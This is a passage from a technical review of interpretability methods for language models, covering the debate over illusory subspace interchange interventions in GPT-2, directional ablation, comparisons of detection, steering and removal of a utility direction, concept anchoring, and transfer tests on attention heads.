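The reply is to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which shows that a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Its smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $x$ by adding twice the second value to the third. The first value varies with the input but never affects the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and only the third passes the input on.

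The direction $v$ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the two hidden values that don't normally contribute to the output. Replacing input 1's projection onto $v$ with input 5's changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, exactly as if $v$ carried the input. This happens because the swap transfers variation from the first value to the second, where it affects the output.

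Directional ablation has the same problem. Setting the projection onto $v$ to zero turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, so the output is zero for every input. Ablating the third hidden value, which does carry the input, also makes the output zero for every input, so no output measurement can distinguish the direction the network uses from the one it doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in the smallest GPT-2, using the kind of two-name prompts that Li and Janson used. To pick the right name, the model uses information about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction so that swapping along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this inside the feed-forward part of layer 8, where activations have 3,072 entries but pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions there have no effect on anything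 later.

The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each swap removed. At 100 per cent, the names are equally likely on average.

| What the swap replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the feed-forward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
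| Only the part they cannot read | 0% | 0.0% |
| A direction trained in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Neither part of the feed-forward direction has nearly as much effect as the whole, and replacing all the activations there made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The small network showed the same pattern. But they found a direction in the residual stream that they consider faithful to the model's computation, and they think swaps there are less prone to the illusion.

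Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will often have a part that does nothing by itself. They claim that the third hidden value in the small network would fail the test that keeps only the readable part. That part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using it to swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

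However, the failure comes from the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues swap along vectors of length 1. When the readable part is scaled to that length, the output is 5, so the third value passes. According to a footnote in the reply, this scaling would strengthen the objection, but in this network it removes the objection. The misleading direction $v$ also passes, because the network has only one output, so the readable part of every direction points the same way. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between used and unused directions artificial.

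The objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 answers 91.6 per cent of these prompts correctly. They also point out that halving a logit difference can mean very little, since it might only lower the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect like this would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that such directions would work for any other pair.

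The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found interchange accuracies of about 4 per cent in the feed-forward part and 70 per cent in the residual stream.

The risk in directional ablation depends on how the researcher found the direction. Training a direction to change the output favors directions that include dormant parts. An accurately estimated difference in means leaves out any part whose average is the same with and without the concept, such as the second hidden value in the small network.

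### Detecting, steering and removing

A direction can also do well on one test and badly on another. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project, compared several ways of finding a direction in Llama-2-7b-chat for how pleasant a situation is. It used pairs of sentences in which one situation is more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting a mask when visiting a pet store is more pleasant than forgetting one when visiting a nursing home.

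- **Detecting:** logistic regression classified the pairs best, at about 83 per cent. Simply subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" reached 78 per cent, and random directions about 60.
- **Steering:** the researchers added each direction while the model continued a sentence, and a sentiment classifier scored the result. Most directions worked, but logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers.
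- **Removing:** they ablated each direction and trained a new classifier on separate data. Ablating the logistic-regression or love-minus-hate direction made no visible difference. The difference in means worked about as well as LEACE.

The direction that worked best for detection was therefore among the worst for removal. The researchers suspect that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations that help classify the pairs but hardly affect the model's later layers.

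Removal is also more sensitive than steering to errors in the direction. Ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the true one leaves nearly half of the gap between the class averages, but adding it still moves the activation 90 per cent as far along the true direction as adding the true one would. The study covers one model and one concept. It scored removal with a probe, so it doesn't show which ablation changed the model's output most.

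### A concept with a dimension of its own

Nobody knows in advance where a trained language model represents a concept, which makes it hard to say what complete removal should look like. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained small networks to compress a colour into four or five dimensions and reconstruct it. During training, they pulled the representations of about 83 labelled examples of red, out of some 96,000 examples, towards the first dimension.

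Projecting out that dimension's direction raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other six colours they report unchanged. Deleting the weights that write and read the dimension raised the error for red to 0.33, but also raised the error for cyan, red's opposite, to 0.34. Nothing in the training had kept cyan out of red's dimension. (If cyan lies at the negative end, the projection formula should have damaged it too, so the experiment may have removed only positive projections.)

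In a second version, the training also pushed every colour away from the dimension, to reserve it for red. Deleting the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan and the other colours intact. Removing a concept cleanly therefore requires both knowing where it is and having other concepts somewhere else, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee either.

The size of the error depends on what the later layers do once the concept is removed, so it doesn't measure how complete the removal was. A network that has lost all information about red would have an expected error of 0.25 if it produced middle grey and 0.33 if it produced random colours.

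These results come from the most selective model in each set of 60 training runs, and the selectivity of weight deletion varied considerably between runs. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that red inputs might still have unusually short vectors before the network rescales them, which could reveal the deleted concept. They have not tried the method on a transformer, where information might bypass the reserved dimension through the residual stream.

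### How much evidence is enough?

One response is to combine several partial tests, because they fail for different reasons. A probe can succeed because of a spurious correlation, and an ablation can have an effect because it damages the model generally, but both are less likely to happen with the same direction. The utility-dataset project recommends judging a direction by detection, steering and removal together. Quirke (2026) reports in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that researchers already commonly combine probes, ablation and activation patching, though without an agreed protocol.

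Quirke asks for more evidence, because the usual tests can all give positive results even when a stronger claim is false. He studied attention heads in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. A probe could identify the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's own activations over the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it.

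Even so, the head seems to carry something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. When Quirke moved its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but a control that didn't change the operation raised it by 1.338 nats.

In another experiment, a probe could easily read from a direction in Qwen's residual stream whether a sum used plus or minus, but adding that direction never switched the answer in 32 attempts each way.

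Quirke's transfer test is the right test of whether a component holds a reusable instruction. Failing it doesn't invalidate an ablation result, because an output can depend on a direction that works only in its original context. A researcher who claims only that the output depends on the direction doesn't need the transfer test, but still needs the controls.

A reusable instruction may still exist despite these failures. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. In a check on Qwen, adding a known task vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else. The test may therefore fail to detect a reusable instruction in the setting where the heads failed it.
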